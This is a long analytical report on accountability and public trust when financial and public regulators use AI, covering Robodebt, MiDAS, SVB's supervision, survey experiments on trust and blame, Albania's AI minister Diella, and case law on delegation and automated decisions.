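Australia settled a class action over Robodebt in 2020 for about A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation, or roughly A$280 for each of 400,000 people. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission exposed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. The inquiry therefore led to much more money for the victims, although nobody went to prison as a result. When the corruption findings came out in March 2026, the welfare body ACOSS (2026) nevertheless said they would be "devastating" for victims and their families.

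Michigan's victims waited longer and received less. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they were entitled to money. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. Divided equally among 40,000 people, this would have been $500 each before legal fees. But Michigan Public (2022) reported that many of the people wrongly accused could not claim, because the settlement covered only those who first had money taken from them on or after a certain date. Those who qualified were due to receive more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed.

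The Dutch government was more generous, promising at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. It initially expected about 26,000 victims, but more than 60,000 parents applied, and assessing their claims became a large bureaucratic task. The scheme has cost billions of euros. In late 2024 Palmen, the lawyer who wrote the 2017 memo, became the junior minister in charge of redress.

### Silicon Valley Bank and its supervisors

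Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose, and had removed its protection against that risk. When SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023.

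The Federal Reserve supervised SVB through its regional bank in San Francisco, under a board in Washington, and within two weeks of SVB's failure people were disputing which of the two was responsible. *SF Fed bank's Daly not responsible for SVB failure* (Saphir, 2023) reported that Alex Mehran, a former chair of the San Francisco bank's board, blamed staff in Washington and not the regional bank's president, Mary Daly. Yet the San Francisco bank did the on-the-ground supervision of small and midsize banks. At a congressional hearing that month, the committee's chair, Patrick McHenry, told regulators there was an "appearance of lack of accountability", according to *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (Claims Journal, 2023).

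Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed published a 114-page review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with material that regulators normally keep confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). The review openly criticized the Fed's work, but Fed staff wrote it. In 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, hired a consulting firm, Starling, to examine the failure again. Starling had issued two of four planned reports by the end of November.

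| Review | Did supervisors see the danger? | Did they act? | Why supervision failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, April 2023 | Not its full extent | Not enough to get problems fixed quickly | Long transition to stricter rules; reluctance to apply large-bank standards early |
| Starling, September 2026 | Knew, or should have known, by March 2022 | No | Fear of acting wrongly; committee decisions; unclear accountability |
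| Starling, November 2026 | Yes, months before the failure | Yes, substantially, but it did not solve the problems | Authority divided between Washington and the regional banks |

Starling's two reports seem to disagree about whether supervisors acted. Both could be right if supervisors held many meetings and raised many findings but did nothing that forced SVB to deal with its exposure to interest rates.

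The reviews describe supervisors' thinking at length. Starling interviewed 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed, and one who worked on liquidity said that in 2021 they "found weaknesses in all the areas we had looked at," according to McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the 2023 review acknowledges that SVB's liquidity ratings nevertheless stayed satisfactory. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), drawing on Bowman's summary, reports that examiners also believed doing nothing was personally safer than risking a wrong action.

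Named supervisors have faced only limited accountability for the failure. Barr answered questions in Congress, and Daly faced criticism there. Azher Abbasi, who led supervision at the San Francisco Fed, left later in 2023, and PYMNTS's *Executive Vice President of San Francisco Fed to Retire* reported the departure as a retirement. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* states that the new effort "is not about assigning blame". Starling's second report describes problems that go beyond particular officials, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026).

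Part of the difficulty was that the Fed's leaders disagreed about who was in charge. Starling asked four people who had served as vice chair for supervision, or done the job without the title, what powers it carried. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported that three described an executive who could direct supervision and one described a federation in which the regional banks shared authority. A named official is supposed to hold the legal power to decide and to answer for its use. That is hard to arrange if the people in the post disagree about what the power is.

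The new review has accountability problems of its own. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June, Democratic senators objected that Starling seemed deeply connected to Randal Quarles, who designed the Fed's 2019 loosening of bank rules, and that Bowman had voted for those changes. Starling's first report then cleared both Quarles and the 2018 law behind the changes. The report may be right, but the Fed did not release it in full in September, so outsiders had to rely on Bowman's summary. Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, noted that after more than three years, the biggest question for many people was still who bears the blame.

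SVB's failure therefore suggests that regulators using AI have less individual accountability to lose than one might expect, because human supervision already led to few visible consequences for particular officials. But investigators could at least ask an examiner what worried them and why they had not pressed harder. An examiner who had relied on an AI tool's rating might have had little to say.

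As one of its responses, the Fed now requires examination teams to send supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which would be useful with or without AI. The reports create a record of decisions not to act and give a senior official the chance to overrule them. But examiners will report a matter only if they feel unsure, and a fluent AI summary or a clear score may remove their doubt even when the problem remains. Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%, so fewer people there will be able to raise doubts.

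### Errors against firms and errors in their favour

A regulator's AI is unlikely to cause another Robodebt among large banks. Most people pursued under Robodebt had little money and no lawyer, and many simply paid. A large bank's lawyers and accountants can identify the errors in a wrong finding within days. If a tool produced false findings against hundreds of banks, the industry would notice the pattern almost immediately.

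Banks may even have too much influence over regulators. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, Democratic senators have pressed Bowman about unconfirmed reports that she may have pressured examiners, or removed them from their roles, after bank executives complained to her. If a bank can have an examiner moved, it can presumably also get a regulator to reconsider an unwelcome AI score.

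Small firms and individuals are in a weaker position. A two-person payment company may accept a poor rating because challenging it would cost more than making the changes the regulator wants. A candidate for a bank's board may withdraw when the supervisor raises concerns, and never learn that they came from a mistranslated questionnaire. The benefits cases are a better guide to what these firms and individuals face, including that a successful appeal can correct one decision but leave the faulty method in use.

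Errors in a firm's favour draw no such challenge. SVB did not appeal against its satisfactory liquidity rating. Its depositors might have objected, but supervisory ratings are confidential, and the public learned about this one only after the bank had failed. The victims of Robodebt and MiDAS at least received letters telling them what the state had decided, and people like them went to court and eventually exposed both systems. Nobody notifies depositors, investors or the other banks that pay into the insurance fund when a supervisor is too lenient.

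Firms' complaints could gradually bias an AI tool towards leniency. Suppose a tool rates 400 firms and gets 40 of them wrong, 20 too harshly and 20 too leniently. The firms successfully contest 15 of the harsh ratings, and nobody contests the lenient ones, so the regulator's record of known errors contains only overly harsh ratings. If its engineers adjust the tool to avoid those errors, they will make it more lenient overall and probably increase the number of dangerous firms it passes. Complaints can bias human supervisors in the same way.

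How easily mistakes can be found and corrected also depends on the technology. Robodebt's fault was easy to state, so once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify every debt that depended on it and reduce them all to zero. A language model that overlooks a weakness in one bank's accounts may have read the next bank's correctly. To find its other mistakes, people might have to reread the original files, which a regulator that had kept only the summaries could not do.

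## What AI does to public trust in a regulator

Most people never deal directly with the regulators of banks or medicines and learn about them mainly from the news. If one of these regulators adopts AI, public trust in it may depend more on what journalists, politicians and the regulator say about the AI than on how well it works. Experiments on tax, benefits, policing and the courts give some support to the common worry that AI will erode public trust, but hardly any of the evidence comes from supervision.

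The worry also combines three questions: whether people trust AI, whether they trust the regulator that uses it, and whether they accept a particular decision. A candidate for a bank's board may trust both AI and the ECB and still appeal against a refusal based on factual errors. A saver who dislikes AI may trust the ECB without ever wondering what software its supervisors use. The consequences also differ, since people who distrust AI may vote for stricter laws, while people who distrust a bank supervisor may withdraw their money from a bank.

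Many opinion surveys measure only attitudes to AI, so they don't show how much the public trusts a regulator. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 survey of people in 142 countries that found large regional differences in trust in AI for decision-making. In a 2024 survey in Portugal, transparency and strong regulation mattered most for trust in AI in public administration. Someone who wants AI strongly regulated may even want the regulator to do more of what it already does.

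People's opinions about a public agency's use of AI partly reflect their opinions of the agency. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues had 4,200 American adults read about AI in policing. Some read that the local sheriff would use it and others that the FBI would. People trusted the sheriff more to use the same tools responsibly, and they were more willing to pay taxes for them and share personal data. If the same holds for supervision, people will judge a regulator's AI largely by what they already think of the regulator, and a distant body like the ECB may start at a disadvantage.

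### What people think when they learn that government uses AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on trust in government, which was conducted in the UK. It analysed answers from 1,198 people, who each read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and risk assessments for bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI handled routine parts of it and brought clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but warned about dependence on AI, decisions that people could not fully contest, or the system's opacity. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions.

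| What participants read | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI helps and brings benefits | 3.71 | about 4.5 |
| The same, with a warning about dependence | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| The same, with a warning about contesting decisions | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| The same, with a warning about opacity | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits of AI, they trusted the government more but felt less in control. Ministers and critics could therefore cite these findings selectively to argue either that AI builds public confidence or that it destroys it.

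The warnings had much larger effects. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read one wanted the state to use less AI. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read the warning about contesting decisions were less likely to believe they could effectively challenge a state decision. Participants therefore seem to have understood that warning as a point about accountability.

The fall in trust is weaker evidence against AI than it looks, though. People read warnings that the state would lose its own expertise or make decisions they could not properly challenge, which would also be bad news about a department run entirely by humans. No group read an equally critical account of human officials, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of bad news. The experiment also didn't test AI use with a named official who would explain and reconsider decisions, so it can't show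 how much trust that safeguard would restore.

Wuttke and colleagues predict "failure through success". They expect early gains in efficiency to win support, but trust to fall as AI is used more widely and the public learns about its problems. But they measured how people answered a few questions right after reading a short text, in a survey with a median length of 6.5 minutes. People who live with a government's AI for years might become more worried, or they might stop noticing it.

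*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) reports a nationally representative US experiment on trust in government, companies, police precincts and hospitals. Linking an institution to AI tended to reduce trust in it, but trust in government agencies rose slightly, which the researchers found puzzling. These results and the British ones make it hard to claim that AI lowers trust in public bodies regardless of what people hear about it.

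None of these experiments concerns a regulator that supervises firms. Some of the best research on inspectors measures the quality of their work rather than public trust. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a partnership with the US Environmental Protection Agency in which an earlier machine-learning tool for choosing inspections increased the detection of hazardous waste violations by 82%. The researchers now propose a randomised trial that would gradually give inspectors access to a similar tool for air pollution.

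If an AI tool helps inspectors find 82% more violations with the same effort, the agency has become better at its job and in that respect deserves more trust. But people who have never heard of the tool have no reason to change their minds about the agency. A regulator could also lose trust after bad publicity about a tool that had improved its inspections.

The experiments on tax and benefits may also apply poorly to supervision, because participants could imagine the decision being about them, and few people can imagine that of a bank's liquidity rating. The people whose confidence matters most to a bank supervisor may be worried depositors during a crisis. Their general trust in government, as surveyed in calm times, may not predict whether they leave their money in the bank. The claim that AI erodes confidence in regulators is therefore an inference from other parts of government, and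 even there, whether AI raises or lowers trust depends on what people hear about it.

### People who would rather have a machine

Distrust of officials could also lead some people to favour AI. Someone who believes inspectors go easy on firms where they hope to work later may prefer a machine because it has no such motive.

There is some evidence that people are open to the use of algorithms in public policy. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2018) tested people's trust in algorithms that forecast political events and whether offenders would commit new crimes. People trusted them quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or had just read that humans were equally good at the task. When participants chose between algorithms that differed in several features at once, several features that worry scholars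 hardly affected their choices. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of experiments from 2020 to 2026, likewise concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

These findings show that many people will listen to an algorithm, but not that they turn to algorithms because they distrust officials. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who trust a particular agency with people who don't, and see which group gains more confidence when the agency adopts AI. In the policing experiment, Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing, in which AI forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. If distrust of the police made people prefer a machine, one might have expected Black Americans to be more supportive.

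People may reason that the agency chooses the tool. A police force they consider unfair will also decide what data to use and what to do with the results.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has gone unusually far in presenting AI as a remedy for corrupt officials. The case concerns public procurement rather than supervision, but the appeal to the public is the same. The government's AI system, Diella, began as a chatbot in January 2025 and became a cabinet minister later that year, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). DW reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible".

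On paper, it was clear who was accountable for Diella, the AI minister. According to Tirana Times, the president's decree appointing Rama also gave him direct responsibility for Diella.

In December 2025, about three months after the appointment, anti-corruption prosecutors announced findings about rigged tenders at the National Agency for the Information Society, which had built Diella. Tirana Times reported that two senior agency officials were put under house arrest. By August 2026, prosecutors were accusing senior officials there of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks. These are still allegations, and they concern people at the agency, not anything Diella did. But because of them, the avatar's first anniversary passed in controversy, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted.

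Diella's actual role is hard to establish. According to Charter 97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said in a December analysis that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, though they still considered Albania's overall compliance with EU standards "problematic". This is hard to reconcile with IntelliNews, which was still reporting in August 2026 that Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that nobody outside knew whether Diella had been trained as an independent system.

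Rama made a more modest promise when he later presented a new procurement model. He stressed that technology would support every stage but that humans would still make the decisions, according to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë, siguri*. He also said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system, with Diella supervising steps such as technical specifications and bid evaluation.

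In the same speech, Rama offered better evidence than the avatar. He said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. He also said that 23% of contracts in Albania had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. Such figures have weaknesses, since officials who rig a tender can arrange for a second bidder to lose, but outsiders can check them. Diella dates from 2025, so it can hardly explain an improvement since 2012.

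None of this measures whether Albanians came to trust procurement more or less, but it does show a flaw in the argument for preferring a machine. The people who write an AI system's criteria, control its data and award its maintenance contract can still take bribes, even if the system can't. A regulator that presents AI as proof of its impartiality encourages the public to overlook those people.

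### Explanations and promises of human involvement

Regulators often try to reassure people by explaining what the AI does or by promising that a human remains involved. Experiments suggest that both can work.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared two kinds of transparency: explaining an algorithm's decision and making the algorithm accessible to outsiders. Participants read about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation did more for trust than access. The gain extended partly to trust in the human official, but the effects varied between the two cases. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, reports mixed results from a later replication by Fang and colleagues, which confirmed that explanations raise trust but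 found that access mattered as well.

Explaining a particular decision also does more for accountability than giving access to the code, since few rejected applicants could read the code. Public lists of AI systems help even less if they offer "visibility without contestability", as *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) argues about Canada's list.

In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people, every kind of explanation they tested increased trust. In the smaller sample, people who got an explanation were also more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation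 contains. If so, a poor explanation could increase trust nearly as much as a good one. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any output, including a wrong one, at almost no cost.

Fewer studies have tested promises of human involvement. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo reported evidence from an online experiment that public trust in AI depends on an assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop". The ECB and the FDA already give this assurance.

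In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether human oversight is a remedy for AI's risks or a way to induce unwarranted trust. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a system are supposed to detect and correct its mistakes, which should build trust among the people it affects. But people can come to trust the system just from hearing that a reviewer exists, even if no reviewer has corrected a mistake.

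Suppose a regulator announces that an official checks every AI summary. In the first year, each check takes half an hour, and the officials catch most of the errors. In the second year, the regulator takes on ten times as many files without hiring anybody, each check takes three minutes, and the officials miss most of the errors. The announcement is still true, and a survey experiment that showed people the announcement would get the same result in both years.

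Publishing the results of a test of human review gives the public better evidence than announcing that review takes place, because a regulator with poor review would find it harder to pass the test. In an invented example, suppose half of all regulators have effective human review. If all of them announce that a person checks every summary, an outsider should still put the chance that a given regulator's review works at 50%. Now suppose they all plant errors in their files and publish how many the reviewers find. If 90% of the regulators with effective review report a good result, and 20% of the others do so through luck or because they planted easy errors, a good result raises the chance that a regulator's review works to about 82%.

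There is evidence that the public doesn't always make this distinction. Schiff and colleagues also varied what participants read about whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use its AI tools properly, but this made no detectable difference to their attitudes. If the researchers divided the 4,200 participants about equally, each group had some 2,100 people, enough to detect quite a small effect. Yet an agency's understanding of its tools is one of the best grounds for deciding whether to trust it with them. People may still care about this. They may have assumed that any agency using AI is competent, or paid little attention to a sentence about staffing.

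Reassuring people about AI doesn't always increase their trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium that gave people general information about ethical AI. The information had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy, and their existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI were better predictors of both. A regulator should probably not expect a published page of AI principles to increase trust much.

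Reassurance can also be legitimate. A regulator that kept quiet about excellent human review would leave people more suspicious than they needed to be, and too little trust in a bank supervisor can do real damage. O'Neill's advice to be trustworthy first, and then give people good evidence of it, leaves room for plenty of communication. But it implies that a rise in a survey score is a poor test of that communication. A better test is whether the regulator could have said the same thing if its safeguards had failed.

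### Who gets the blame when AI is wrong

Trust experiments usually involve a tool that works. When a tool fails, officials might hope to blame it, and Hood's theory of blame avoidance suggests that they will try. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the public lets them shift the blame.

Researchers put the question to about 4,200 Americans in three samples, using a story about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, the judge either follows an algorithm's advice to give probation or overrules its advice to give prison. Legal scholars had feared that following an algorithm would shield a judge from blame and that ignoring one would increase it.

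In the first two samples, participants blamed the judge slightly more than when there was no advice, by about 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and 6% when the judge overruled it. In the third sample, the differences were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge. Advice from a probation officer had a similar effect to advice from an algorithm.

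Many participants seemed to feel that a judge who follows an algorithm has handed over a decision the judge should have made. This feeling appeared to explain about two thirds of the increase in blame for following the algorithm, although other differences between participants can easily distort this kind of analysis. People with little trust in experts were more forgiving of a judge who overruled the algorithm. They apparently counted the algorithm among the experts, which is further evidence against the idea that distrustful people prefer a machine.

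A supervisor who signs an assessment based on an AI summary is in a similar position to the judge. If the finding carries over, the public will not accept "the system didn't flag it" as an excuse. But the consequence for the judge was very mild. Strangers rated the judge slightly worse, and the extra blame did not change whether they would vote for the judge.

In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) told 2,483 Dutch participants about discrimination in a public service by either a human or an algorithm. Participants held the public organisation just as responsible in both cases. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, by contrast, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) found that 1,098 citizens in China blamed the authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision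 or assisted with it. The AI-assisted version is the closest to how regulators work today. The two studies differ in country, error and questions asked, so it is impossible to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

Another experiment measured blame by how much people punished those who had delegated a task. The punishment was lighter if a machine had failed at the task than if a person had. The delegators did not seem to expect this, so they had not chosen the machine to avoid punishment.

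How researchers ask about blame appears to affect the answers a great deal. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that people who saw an AI as more human-like blamed it more and the company behind it less, but the company's blame did not fall when people rated each party separately. If people have to divide a fixed amount of blame, blaming the AI more means blaming others less. The judge experiments used separate ratings, which may partly explain why blaming the algorithm did not reduce the blame on the judge.

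Some real forums blame each party separately, and others divide a fixed total between them. A parliamentary committee can criticise the regulator, its supplier and its chief executive as harshly as it likes, and blaming one doesn't reduce the blame on the others. A court that apportions damages has to divide a fixed total. It can't make the AI pay, so any share that people would naturally give to the AI has to fall on someone else, possibly the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies this by having mock jurors allocate fault with the AI as a possible recipient and then without it.

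Human advisers can absorb responsibility as well. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers rated how responsible advisers were for other people's unselfish behaviour. When the person had followed unselfish advice, human advisers scored 37.5 on average and AI advisers 35.0. When the person had rejected a human adviser's selfish advice, that adviser scored only about 16. Whether the person took the advice mattered far more than whether it came from a machine. These scores concern credit for good behaviour, and blame may work differently, but they suggest that a regulator may be no more able to shift blame onto its AI than onto its consultants.

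A regulator could reduce the blame it gets for an algorithm's mistakes by buying the algorithm from a supplier. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that people held an organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm in-house than when an outside company had. Replications of an older experiment, with 3,600 people, also found that politicians can reduce blame for a failed service by contracting it out, though the effect was generally weaker in East Asia. This gives regulators an incentive to buy AI tools rather than build them, even though a regulator that builds its own tool is better placed to explain the tool's mistakes than one that bought a product it does not understand.

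Most of these experiments also make it easier to assign blame than it would be in supervision. Participants are told that something went wrong, that an algorithm was involved and who made the decision. When a bank fails after an AI tool ranked it too low to examine, the public sees only the failure. People can't decide how much to blame the tool, or the official who relied on it, until someone with access to the files discloses the ranking.

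## What the law requires of the official who decides

A court that reviews a supervisory decision checks whether the person who made it had the power to do so, considered the case properly and gave adequate reasons. Judges developed most of these rules for ministers, civil servants and committees, long before any regulator used AI. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, point out that the requirements of legality and accountability still apply when public bodies in the EU automate their decisions. Newer laws on data and AI add some protection, but much of it no longer applies once a human takes part in the decision.

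### Handing the power to a machine

In English law, whoever holds a power must use it personally unless the law allows delegation. An authority therefore takes a legal risk if a computer appears to have made its decision, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law*. Ministers could not govern if they had to make every decision themselves, so the courts have softened the rule. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company whose factory the government had requisitioned complained that a civil servant had made the decision instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal held that the civil servant's decision was the minister's own. An official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the minister has delegated nothing, as Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions*.

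The judges could accept this because Parliament could hold the minister to account for giving the work to an unsuitable official. A computer program fits this arrangement badly because nobody can question or discipline it. Illingworth expects problems when algorithms make or assist decisions in a minister's name. Butler (2025) goes further in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, arguing that the rule against delegation, which should keep discretion with the right decision-maker, has become so permissive that it now facilitates delegation, and that it will struggle to accommodate algorithms.

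The *Carltona* principle developed in cases about ministers, while many regulators rely on their own statutes. The FCA's statute lets it assign functions to committees, officers and members of staff, and an AI agent is none of these. If an agent closed market-abuse alerts by itself, the FCA would probably have to argue that a member of staff had already made the decision by setting the criteria, and that the agent merely applied them. That argument is good if the criterion is a minimum trade size, but poor if the instruction is to close any alert that looks innocent, because the agent then has to judge which alerts qualify.

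The leading EU case is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two other bodies run a scheme to even out the cost of scrap metal, and ordered an Italian steel company to pay into it. The Court of Justice annulled the order. It accepted that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use, but said that delegating a wide discretion would bring about "an actual transfer of responsibility". The Court was less strict in 2014, when it upheld the EU securities regulator's emergency power to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) because legislation set conditions on the power and courts could review its use.

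Both cases involved organisations with their own staff, and a court might not treat software as a delegate at all. If a court did, the ECB could safely let a tool check whether a questionnaire is complete. It would find it much harder to defend a tool that decided whether a candidate had "good repute", because that is a matter of judgement.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to Joseph Pintarich, who owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest.

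The Federal Court of Australia explained how this happened in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The responsible officer, Ian Celantano, had typed some details into a template, and a computer generated the letter. He did not read it before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

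Two of the three judges concluded that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. In their view, making a decision generally means reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. They accepted that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one and that the result might seem unfair, but they thought such cases would be rare.

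The third judge, Justice Kerr, doubted that such cases would be rare, because government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a faulty version and signs it unread. He thought that letting officials disown an apparent decision by pointing to what had been in their minds would undermine administrative law. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) describes the refusal as a missed opportunity.

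The majority's rule creates an odd incentive, because the less thought an officer gives an automated letter, the more easily the agency can disown it. Suppose an Australian regulator's AI agent tells a bank that an inquiry is closed, and the bank dismisses its lawyers. The regulator could argue that no official had reached that conclusion and continue the inquiry. Under Kerr's approach, the regulator would have to treat the message as its own, which would give it a strong reason to check what its agents send. The public would not necessarily have to live with every machine error. Kerr noted that officials can sometimes remake a decision that was legally defective from the start, though the tax office had chosen not to argue this.

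A person refused by an automated system could be even worse off than Pintarich, because on the majority's reasoning there might be no decision for a court to review. Huggins warned that unreviewable errors in automated processes would affect public trust in government.

### Statutes that name someone responsible

A legislature can avoid this problem by specifying who is treated as having made a computer's decision. HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) quotes section 6A of Australian social security law, under which a decision made by a computer program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary", the head of the department. Huggins reported that by July 2017 a journalist had found 29 federal provisions that let computers make decisions on an officer's behalf.

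The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts Australia's federal bills. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system needs express legal authority to make a decision, and the law must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The guidance distinguishes objective criteria from matters of judgement, such as whether someone is "a fit and proper person" and whether to start an investigation. Both judgements are central to supervision, and departments should take legal advice before automating either. Under an earlier version of the guidance, *Automated decision making* (2025), the person who arranges for the system must usually take reasonable steps to ensure that a human could validly have made its decisions.

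The guidance lists the usual nominees as a minister, a senior official or, where an agency has its own legal personality, "the entity itself". The last option is a weakness because many regulators are separate legal entities. A regulator could therefore become the nominee for its own computer, leaving outsiders with no individual to question.

A clause that names a person as the decision-maker settles only whose decision it is. A court then has a decision to review and a person it can give orders to, but a department head who is deemed to have made 5,000 decisions overnight knows nothing about any of them. Section 6A was already in force during Robodebt, and investigators still needed years to establish who had done what.

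The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government's consultation received more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. Independent MP Kate Chaney lost patience and introduced her own bill in September. It would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reported that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still working on its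 own safeguards.

### Whether the official considered the case

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. The Court required the Secretary to consider the evidence before deciding, but not to attend the hearings. Examiners could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it.

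The Court struck down the order in 1938 because the agents had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case. By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened, because courts should no more probe an official's mental processes than a judge's. US officials must therefore consider the evidence, but people who challenge a decision can rarely question the official about whether he did so.

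Under a 1971 ruling, however, a court may question officials if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the reason was contrived.

A supervisor who relies on an AI summary could argue that the tool only sifts the evidence, as subordinates always have. Software logs might give challengers a way around Frankfurter's rule against asking officials how they reached a decision. A log showing that the official opened a 60-page file for 40 seconds would suggest that the official didn't read it, without anyone having to ask. The agency would probably reply that the court should judge the decision on the record, and that the log is not part of the record.

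UK courts apply a rule that depends less on the official's state of mind. In *Tameside*, the education secretary ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep selective schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. He lost the case. Lord Diplock's test was whether the education secretary had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

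Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those reasonable steps should include checking that the system is suitable and reliable. This would help a rejected applicant, because it is easier to establish from documents and dates what the authority did to test its tool than to establish what an official had in mind.

However, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if more checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests that courts should review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more central the tool's reliability becomes to a rational decision. Under either approach, a regulator that had never tested whether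 its tool missed disclosures would have some difficulty defending its inquiries.

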